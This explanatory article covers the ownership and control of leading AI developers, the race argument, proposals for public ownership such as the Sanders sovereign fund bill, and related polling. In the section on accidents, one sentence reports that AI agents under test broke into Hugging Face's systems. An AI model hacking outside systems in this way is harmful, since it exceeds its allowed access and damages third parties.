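# Who should control advanced AI: public, private or elite ownership, and the argument from race dynamics

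## What does it mean to control advanced AI, and who controls it now?

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. A handful of companies build it, most of them in the United States and most of the rest in China, and people disagree about whether those companies should keep owning and directing it. Some would leave it in private hands under ordinary regulation. Others want governments to buy shares, run their own laboratories or take the companies over, and a few propose a single project shared among several countries. The prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, raises the stakes because whoever directs such a system might gain more wealth and power than existing laws and elections can check.

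Much of the debate relies on comparing AI development to an arms race or to a struggle between elites in which the winner shuts everyone else out. Critics say both comparisons exaggerate the danger of cooperating with rivals, or of letting AI develop with nobody in charge.

### Ownership, control and five powers

Ownership is legal title to a company or a system, including the right to its profits and usually to votes. Control is the practical power to decide what AI to build, who may use it, for what, and when to stop it. Owners don't always have control. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that thousands of small shareholders owned the large American companies of their day, while managers with little stock ran them. At AI companies, founders and their lawyers usually separate ownership from control deliberately, through the charter,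 which sets out the rights attached to each kind of share.

It helps to break control down into five powers, since different people often hold them:

- The power to receive profits belongs to shareholders. It settles who grows rich if the technology succeeds, but a shareholder without votes can do little to steer the company beyond refusing it more money.
- The power to vote and appoint directors matters because directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Whoever picks them has the last word inside the company, at least on paper.
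- The power to decide on training and release lies from day to day with executives and senior researchers. They choose which model to train next, how long to test it and which customers get it.
- The power to set legal limits belongs to legislatures, regulators and courts, and governments can use it without owning a single share.
- The power to supply or withhold computing power belongs to chip makers and to the owners of data centres. A developer that loses access to their machines cannot go on, whatever its charter provides.

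Under private control, a company's shareholders, directors and managers make the main decisions, within the law. Under public control, bodies answerable to citizens make those decisions, with or without state ownership. Under elite control, a small group that others cannot remove makes them, whether its members work in companies or in government.

These categories overlap. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, is a private company, but Norway's government pension fund holds shares in it, so the Norwegian public owns a small part. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta is therefore under elite control, though its ownership is mostly private and partly public.

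### OpenAI: a foundation on top of a company

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the company OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have both chosen to be public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in its charter. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose. The PBC form permits such sacrifices more clearly than it requires them. Delaware law leaves the balancing to the directors' judgement,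 and only shareholders with a minimum holding, not members of the public, can sue over it. A company can also drop the form, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did in 2024 after starting as a PBC in 2023.

Most of OpenAI's profits go to shareholders other than the Foundation. After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, a stake then worth around $135 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Both percentages have probably shrunk since, because OpenAI has kept raising money. In November 2026 it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and postponed its stock-market listing, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share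 option* (2026).

The Foundation's authority comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake. These rights let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes Delaware attorney general Kathy Jennings, whose office negotiated with OpenAI over the restructuring, describing this as a sole power to appoint and remove directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, says instead that the Foundation alone can appoint directors but shares the right to remove them. If so, someone else, presumably the shareholders, could remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep.

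Jennings also secured terms on training and release that go further than the law on public benefit corporations. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", so they cannot balance those interests against safety. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions and can halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Not For Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring a major loss for the public but said the nonprofit had kept this responsibility.

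It is less certain that anyone would use these powers against the company's management. As Transformer pointed out, the boards of the Foundation and the company were nearly identical, and their members largely deferred to the chief executive, Sam Altman, who sits on the Foundation's board himself. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, which may make the board somewhat more independent on technical questions. But the nonprofit's board already tested its formal authority in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the employees and Microsoft turned out to have more practical power over the choice.

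### Anthropic: founders, a trust and five kinds of share

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has gone to the stock market for its capital. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and that seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, bought a further $26 billion of stock in a private sale. The public got a share of the profits and very little say. Anthropic's stock comes in five classes, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described from the company's filing with the US securities regulator:

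| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | Yes | One per share, together never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
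| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

Ownership and control are unusually separate at Anthropic. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion between them. Amazon owns about 1.92 billion Class N shares, worth about $159 billion at the offer price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Amazon therefore has a larger claim on Anthropic's profits than all seven founders together, but it has no general vote.

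The founders' Class F share decides most questions that come before shareholders, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observed, four people are enough to cast 50.1 percent of the vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The share lapses if the group has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but the gifts will not reduce the founders' control. Anthropic's stated reason for the arrangement is that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Outside shareholders who disagree have no means of acting on that view.

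*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains, from the final prospectus, that the general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four, so the founders do not choose the whole board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 it had four members and a vacancy. Its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and its other members included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and the existing trustees choose new ones. Citizens and ordinary shareholders have no part in that choice, so the trust is a small group that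 most people cannot remove.

The trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can elect and remove its own directors, who could use their majority on the board to dismiss him. They can lose that majority if one of their seats falls vacant. When Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust outnumbered the rest. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the trust had not replaced him by October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie. Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats requires further approval, so the trust appears able to fill only three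 of the seven board seats on its own.

When Anthropic set up the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, a "failsafe" for investors according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In October 2026 loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After Anthropic's S-1 appeared, the AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the trust strongly constrains outside investors, who lack the votes to override it, but constrains founders and staff much less when they agree with each other. The founders and staff are also the people who decide what to train and release.

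Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, making the board harder to take over quickly. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some ordinary requirements, such as having an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, and the trustees must tell the committee in advance whom they plan to appoint.

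### The suppliers of computing power

Anthropic rents much of the computing power it runs on. It has promised to spend about $900 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. According to press reports that thezvi collected, the contracts include $111 billion for Google's cloud service, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, and Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* also lists SpaceXAI, Musk's merged space and AI business, as a supplier.

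Google, which develops the competing Gemini models, is Anthropic's rival, its landlord and the owner of more than 13 percent of its stock. Before the listing, Google had also agreed to provide another $20 billion if conditions were met. It then bought $10 billion of shares in the private sale, leaving $10 billion to come. Google's shares carry no general vote, but as Zinner explains, the suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised money, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if the rent goes unpaid.

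Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers also depend on Anthropic to some degree, since none would lightly lose a customer worth $111 billion. The size of Anthropic's bills may matter more, because it gives the company a reason to keep selling and growing even if its directors would rather slow down. Anthropic held over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and its listing raised about $117 billion more after costs. It could afford a pause of some months, but perhaps not one of several years.

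### Meta, Alphabet and Musk's companies

Extra votes for founders are common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes earned investors higher returns in their first three years than those with one. That helps explain why investors accept the arrangement, but stock returns don't show how well a founder would handle a dangerous technology.

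At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none. The co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the Class B stock, which gives them a little over half of all votes. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and his managers decide on the training and release of Gemini, but Page and Brin together can replace the board above them. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds a majority of the votes, so he alone can settle a question that at Anthropic would take four founders and perhaps the trust. Neither Meta nor Alphabet is a public benefit corporation, and neither has a foundation or trust with the right to choose its directors.

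Musk's position resembles Zuckerberg's. He founded xAI, which develops the Grok models, in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired it in February 2026. He is chief executive of SpaceX and holds a majority of its votes, though he owns less than half of its stock. The merged company also rents computing power to Anthropic, which gives him some leverage over a competitor.

### Gulf funds and China

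Governments already own parts of these companies. MGX, an investment company that the government of Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and it helped to finance Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. MGX's money comes from the state, but voters in the Emirates cannot remove the people who direct it, so its holdings are a form of public ownership that the public does not control. A minority stake of this kind gives the investor a claim on profits but no power over training or release, though a developer that needs more money or another data centre will probably listen to the investor. Proposals for American citizens to hold stakes in AI companies raise the same question of whether the shares would give them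 any say in the companies' decisions.

China's leading AI developers are mostly private firms, such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and the publicly traded companies Alibaba and Tencent. The state directs them by requiring security reviews before chatbots are released to the public, and through state investment funds and Communist Party committees inside companies. It also directs some internet firms through small shareholdings that carry special rights.

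### The race argument

None of the people who hold these powers decides alone how fast to go, because each watches the others. Suppose two developers would both like to spend an extra six months on testing. If only one waits, it may lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence over how the technology turns out, so both cut the testing short. As thezvi reads Anthropic's filing, the company will slow down only along with the whole industry, and it expects to lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Almost everyone in the dispute over ownership cites the danger of this race in arguing for their own side. Heads of companies argue that if they held back, someone less careful would take the lead. Officials in Washington and Beijing can each point to the other government as a reason to direct their own companies more closely. Defenders of private ownership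 warn that a state takeover would slow their country down and let a foreign rival win. Supporters of nationalisation, the transfer of the companies to the state, reply that competing firms will never stop of their own accord and that only a government can make them.

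## What are the arguments for public ownership of advanced AI?

Besides the fear of a race, supporters of public ownership argue that AI is built from humanity's common stock of writing and data, that private owners do not bear all the harm from accidents, and that decisions this large need democratic consent. They also argue that AI is infrastructure prone to monopoly and that a country's security should not depend on a few firms. Each argument, if sound, gives the public some claim on AI companies. But a government can often satisfy such a claim with a tax or a law, so supporters also have to explain why it should own the companies.

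Advocates of public ownership differ on what the public should own. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the companies give half their stock to a public fund. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further. Others want the government to build its own models alongside the private ones, or to turn the companies into public agencies.

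### The common stock of writing and data

Developers train their models on text, pictures and computer code that people all over the world produced, mostly with no thought of AI and no payment from the developers. If people who help create something valuable deserve a share of it, the public deserves a share of advanced AI.

As stated, that principle is too broad, because every novelist learns from earlier novels and nobody concludes that the public owns the new ones. A supporter can answer that a new novelist doesn't put earlier novelists out of work, whereas AI companies expect their products to replace many of the people whose work the products were trained on. Jacobin makes the related argument that executives who predict devastation for workers can hardly call it unfair for the public to take a share of their companies.

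Even so, contributing to something usually entitles people to payment rather than control. A brick supplier, for example, can charge for the bricks but has no say in who lives in the house. Licence fees for training data, or a tax on AI profits that the government paid out as a dividend, would satisfy the argument without any transfer of ownership. The argument is also a poor basis for a national fund, because the contributors live in every country and the fund would pay only one country's citizens.

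Shares differ from a tax in who carries the risk. Fortune (2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that project losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion in 2026. A tax on profits would raise nothing in a loss-making year, but it would also cost taxpayers nothing. A public fund that received its shares for free could at worst see them become worthless, while a government that owned the whole company would have to cover its losses. In return, shareholders gain whenever a company's value rises, which can happen years before it has profits to tax.

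### The cost of accidents

A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, while an accident with advanced AI could injure millions of people who own none. People tend to take too little care when others bear the harm they cause. Supporters of public ownership conclude that the government should own the technology, because it answers to the people who would suffer the harm.

Sitaraman and Pascal make a detailed version of this argument in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in September 2024. They argue that private firms invest far too little in safety research, because its benefits go to everyone, and that commercial pressure pushes firms to release systems without enough testing. If an AI system proved catastrophically dangerous, they would prefer that public employees in a classified facility encounter it first, because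 the US government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked for both government and the AI industry, responded passage by passage to a paper calling for public AI. He argued that the leading developers guard their facilities at least as closely as any classified site, because they fear the same spies. He added that nobody he knew planned to release a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, without adequate testing. His confidence has been harder to share since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) lists the hack among the reasons for growing public concern about AI.

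But public owners have accidents too. The federal government owns the Hanford site in Washington State, where its contractors made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and it is still cleaning up radioactive waste that leaked from the tanks there. The accident argument is mostly a case for outside inspection and the power to block releases, and a regulator can supply both. Liability law alone would not be enough, since a company cannot pay damages that exceed its worth, but compulsory testing and that power do not depend on its ability to pay. A government laboratory would need the same inspectors and might be less willing than a company to listen to them.

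Public ownership might still give the government more technical knowledge. Sitaraman and Pascal think the government cannot do first-rate safety research without advanced models of its own. Lockwood thinks building a parallel set of models for that purpose is hopeless. Government researchers would probably learn most of the same things, for much less money, if a law gave them access to the companies' models.

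### Democratic consent

One argument for public ownership is that people should have a say in decisions that could transform their lives, and shareholder votes give most of them none. Zuckerberg alone can cast a majority of the shareholders' general vote at Meta, as can four founders together at Anthropic. The argument concludes that bodies answerable to citizens should make these decisions.

That conclusion is about public control, which does not require public ownership. Governments decide which medicines can be sold without owning the drug companies. Ownership would give a government more control in one respect, because a regulator can forbid a product but cannot easily make a company build a less profitable one. In *Build AI by the People, for the People*, the security expert Bruce Schneier also considered having the government buy or license companies' models, but rejected the idea because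 a customer cannot see in detail how a company trains its models and has no control over the training.

In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, Schneier complains that companies settle questions such as when to report a user to the police in secret, and argues that a public agency would have to settle them openly. OpenAI, for example, flagged violent conversations that the perpetrator of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had held with ChatGPT. Employees wanted to tell the police, but the company refused. Even without public ownership, Parliament could pass a law on when an AI company must call the police. Public ownership would also raise a new difficulty, because a state chatbot that looked out for dangerous conversations might amount to secret state surveillance of every resident, as a reader named Nick Felker pointed out under the essay.

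Some of the sharpest doubts about public ownership come from the left. Meyerson (2026) recalls the American socialist Michael Harrington's remark that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the harder task is to socialise it, which means putting it under democratic control. Meyerson had Donald Trump in mind, whose administration had by then made deals for stakes in Intel, U.S. Steel and other firms. A president can use such stakes to increase his own power, and voters may gain no more say. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) goes further, describing AI as a tool for cheapening labour that would serve the same purpose under public ownership. That would be true of a state company ordered to maximise its profits, but one with different orders could choose different products, provided someone wrote those orders and enforced them.

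### Infrastructure and monopoly

Very few firms can afford to build advanced AI, and much of the economy may soon depend on what they sell. A firm with no competitors and no regulator tends to overcharge its customers and stop improving. Many societies put such services, including water, in public hands, and supporters of public ownership would do the same with AI. In his earlier essay, Schneier estimated that the computing for a single training run cost more than $100 million. He thought public money for start-ups would not help much, because they rent their computing from the big technology companies and often end up being bought by them.

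Lockwood could not see how an industry whose staff were working more than 60 hours a week could have "little competition". Some advocates of public ownership now partly agree with him. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) describe the best models as basically commodities, with free open-source and Chinese models only a few months behind. If they are right, nobody has a monopoly on models, and customers can choose between suppliers.

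There is less competition further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips, and three companies dominate cloud computing. Lockwood names AMD as a second chip maker but accepts that the chip designers all rely on the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which the US government cannot simply take over.

Even where a monopoly exists, the usual American remedy is regulation rather than public ownership. Most Americans buy their electricity from investor-owned companies whose prices a state commission must approve. Sitaraman and Pascal themselves cite AT&T, a telephone monopoly whose regulated profits paid for the inventions of Bell Labs. AT&T is a good example of what strict rules can achieve, but shareholders owned it throughout.

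### National security

Armies and intelligence agencies increasingly rely on AI. A government with only one or two suppliers must accept their prices and perhaps their politics, and what is profitable for a company may harm the country. Sitaraman and Pascal point to Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding his Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack. They conclude that the government needs AI of its own.

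Lockwood doubted that a successful technology company would cut off the US government over a quarrel with one president, because the company would still face the damaged relationship after that president left office. He may be right that this is unlikely, but a government planning for war still has to consider unlikely refusals. It could reduce the danger without owning ChatGPT, by keeping several suppliers under contract or building a modest system for its own use. Sitaraman and Pascal add that even a small public capacity would help the government negotiate, because a contractor has a reason to lower its price if it knows the government can do the job itself.

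The security argument is stronger outside the United States. Canada can regulate what OpenAI sells there, but OpenAI answers to American law, and the company describes its programme for helping other countries build AI as "in co-ordination with the U.S. government". Schneier observes that data centres on Canadian soil would not change that. Owning a model may be the only way for a country in that position to be sure of having one. Schneier wants Ottawa to redirect its $2 billion programme for national computing capacity towards a public Canadian model.

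### How public provision would work

Sitaraman and Pascal want a public option, a public service that runs alongside private ones. They divide the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. The government would build data centres, train models on them, organise public data for training and hire the staff to do this work. They think existing federal programmes fall short of this. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data, relies on the dominant AI firms for much of what it provides.

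Sitaraman and Pascal propose regulating the companies like public utilities. Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers would have to stay separate, as American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried. Each would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and the law would limit foreign ownership. Applied strictly, the separation rule would presumably stop Google from selling its Gemini models while renting computing power to Anthropic. Lockwood objects that coal and railways are each useful without the other, while data centres are useless without chips, and chips without models to run. That is true, but this dependence gives suppliers more power over rivals that rely on them, which is the problem the rule addresses.

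Schneier and Sanders have a more drastic plan in case investors lose faith in OpenAI and Anthropic. The government would take over both companies. Their model and product developers would work in something like a national laboratory, under the oversight of Congress. Their data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners, and regulators would balance users' fees against the need to raise money for new equipment. The new agencies would refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and aim for useful tools instead of AGI. They could also save energy and money by cooperating on training runs that the two companies now duplicate.

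Investors have not lost faith so far. Schneier and Sanders wrote in August 2026, three months before Anthropic's stock-market listing and OpenAI's latest fundraising. Buying the companies at November's prices would cost much more than buying them in a crash. Running them would be expensive too. Schneier and Sanders point out that Congress already manages a $200 billion research portfolio. Anthropic's spending commitments for a single year would use up more than a third of that, though customers' fees would cover part of the bill.

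Switzerland has already built a public model on a much smaller scale. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 with federal money, and anyone may use it or build on it for free. It has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Schneier estimates that this is perhaps a hundredth as many as the largest commercial models have. He puts its performance a year or two behind the leading companies' models and says it cost a "tiny fraction" of what those companies spend each year, but gives no figure. Part of the saving came from using scientific computers that the Swiss already had.

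A lag of that size hardly matters for helping doctors with paperwork or planning bus timetables. Schneier had argued from the start that wider access would justify public AI even if it improved more slowly and was lower in quality. But the lag matters a great deal for the arguments about accidents and consent, because they concern the most capable systems, and a public model two years behind does not stop companies from building those systems as before. Apertus shows that a small country can own a useful model, but it is little evidence of whether a government could build advanced AI.

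### Could governments find the staff?

Lockwood thinks the biggest obstacle is staffing. Sitaraman and Pascal expect "more affordable mission-driven staff" to join the government, which he calls patently absurd. He thinks experts will keep leaving for the private sector until the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. A researcher on a competitive salary would earn more than the US president. Government decisions wait for the slowest person who has to agree, and poor performers keep their jobs. When Congress fails to pass a budget, work can stop, leaving a data centre full of costly chips idle.

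These are serious problems for an ordinary government department, but a publicly owned laboratory need not be run like one. The Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it and employs the staff. Lockwood himself cites such laboratories as a success, and he recalls that his own employer, a contractor, kept paying him during one budget deadlock. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, sets its own salaries and has paid its chief executive about $10 million in some recent years. Congress could let a public AI laboratory set its own salaries too, if it were willing to defend them to voters.

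Some specialists will also give up money for work they believe in. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. But the institute tests models that others have built, and training an advanced model takes many more people with scarce skills.

A government takeover would at least begin with the companies' existing staff, but they might not stay, as the threatened walkout at OpenAI in 2023 suggests. Schneier and Sanders would put the staff on civil-service pay and tell anyone dissatisfied to go to a private laboratory, if any remain that pay more. This might work after an industry-wide crash. But while Google and Meta are still hiring, the government could end up owning the buildings and the model weights without the people who know how to continue the work.

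### Polls on ownership and control

Many Americans say they favor public ownership, though how many depends on the question. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a large majority supported the Sanders plan. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes a poll from earlier that month in which people selected AI policy ideas from a list. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked about a federal investment fund without mentioning AI.

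| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, 4–5 February 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Favour or oppose "creation of a sovereign wealth investment fund owned by the federal government"? | 36 percent favour, 37 percent oppose, 27 percent not sure |
| Verasight, 3–8 June 2026 | About 1,000 adults | Tick every idea "you would ask your state or federal policymakers to adopt to address AI" | 39.9 percent chose a tax and dividend, the most popular idea; 8.7 percent chose doing nothing |
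| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 849 adults | Support or oppose a plan by "a Senator" to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public"? | 69 percent support, 32 percent oppose |
| Same survey | 841 adults | The same question, with Bernie Sanders named | 64 percent support, 36 percent oppose |
| Same survey | 1,690 adults | Support or oppose federal power to "block the release of an AI system" found to pose a risk? | 81 percent support, 19 percent oppose |
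| Same survey | 1,690 adults | Who should "generally have the final say" when government and AI companies disagree about safety? | 49 percent government, 15 percent companies, 35 percent not sure |

Support for a public fund is 33 points higher in the third row than in the first. Wording probably explains much of the gap. Napolitan asked about a fund belonging to "the federal government" and Verasight about one belonging to "the American public", which sounds friendlier. Napolitan offered "not sure" as an answer, and more than a quarter of voters chose it, while Verasight made people choose a side on the stock transfer. But the polls were also 16 months apart, and only one was about AI. Neither fund question mentioned a cost. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists objections that people might have weighed if they had heard them, including property rights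 and the risk of scaring off investors.

Naming Sanders had a smaller effect. Strong support rose from 21 to 24 percent and strong opposition from 12 to 15 percent. Total support fell by five percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with about 840 people in each group. Verasight's summary (2026) dates the survey to 18–29 June and reports that 48 percent of Republicans backed the plan even when Sanders was named.

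On control, four in five people would let the government block a dangerous system, but only about half would give it the final say in safety disputes when they could also answer "not sure". Other surveys found support for oversight that falls well short of ownership. In Carnegie Endowment (2025), a survey of 1,601 adults in California in June and July 2025, respondents wanted government, industry, universities and civil society to develop safety rules together. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, of the research organisation RAND, asked 2,000 US adults what kinds of organisation they would trust to manage increasingly powerful AI and found very strong support for monitoring.

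People's Policy Project, which favours nationalisation, commissioned a poll that asked Democratic voters directly about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. It reports majority support for healthcare, the electricity grid and the railways. For AI, it says only that far more people were in favour than against, which suggests that many had no firm view. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against. Voters in both parties thought the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would choose the billionaires when the question is worded that way, and the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

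## What would a public shareholding in AI companies achieve?

The 50 percent stock transfer that Verasight asked about comes from a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. Two weeks later, news outlets reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the federal government 5 percent of its stock. Both plans would put shares into a fund for the public, but Sanders wants the voting power as much as the money. A 5 percent stake would give the public some money, though less per person than many people would guess, and almost no say in what the companies do.

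### How the Sanders bill would work

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would cover Nvidia and the big cloud companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, enough to give the Treasury half of the company's shares. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that this would override the board and shareholder votes that companies normally need before issuing stock.

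The tax would also apply every time a company sold new shares or gave them to its staff, because the fund would have to receive an equal number. Suppose OpenAI had raised its $11 billion in November under this rule, from investors who paid a fair price. The company would be worth $11 billion more, so the fund's half would be worth $5.5 billion more, and that gain would come from OpenAI's existing private shareholders. In effect, the bill puts a permanent 50 percent levy on money raised by selling shares. Companies would probably borrow more or grow more slowly.

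A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, as Google would have to do with Gemini. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that AI companies could no longer form joint ventures, or share staff or financing, with companies outside AI. Read literally, the rule forbids any owner that is also in another business, so it might even force Amazon to give up its Anthropic shares.

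Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists and the speaker of the House three. Minority leaders would draw up none, although Sanders's press release describes the lists as bipartisan. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the courts might strike down that protection, as the Supreme Court did in 2020 with a similar one for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

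The commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would name as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors could put the five goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

The fund would receive half of every class of stock, so extra votes would not protect founders. At Meta, the fund would get as many ten-vote shares as already existed. At Anthropic, it would presumably get a second Class F share and a second Class T share, though it's unclear how a trust-appointed board would work with two such shares. Half of the votes would be enough to block any decision that needs a majority, and usually enough to win, since many small shareholders never vote.

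The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the competitive conduct of rival companies. That rule is sensible for prices, but it might also stop the commission from voting for a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, which a common owner would otherwise be well placed to arrange.

### The 5 percent proposal

Unlike the bill, the smaller proposal has no text. Sam Altman suggested handing over OpenAI shares to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, puts the stake at 5 percent. Altman also wanted other leading AI companies to contribute a similar stake to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The Miami Herald describes the shares as a donation to seed the fund and says it was unclear how the government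 would acquire them.

OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* had already proposed something broader, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Sanders's bill cites this proposal as evidence that the industry supports him. But OpenAI had not proposed giving the government half the seats on its board, as the bill would.

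| | Sanders bill | 5 percent proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How the public gets shares | A compulsory tax, paid in new stock | A donation, on terms that nobody has published |
| Companies covered | All with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including chip and data-centre businesses | OpenAI, plus other leading developers if they agree |
| Who votes the shares | Seven commissioners, who also name directors | Not settled |
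| Who gets the money | The public, through payments and services; up to 5 percent of the fund's value a year, if Congress approves | Citizens, in OpenAI's paper; no payout rule |

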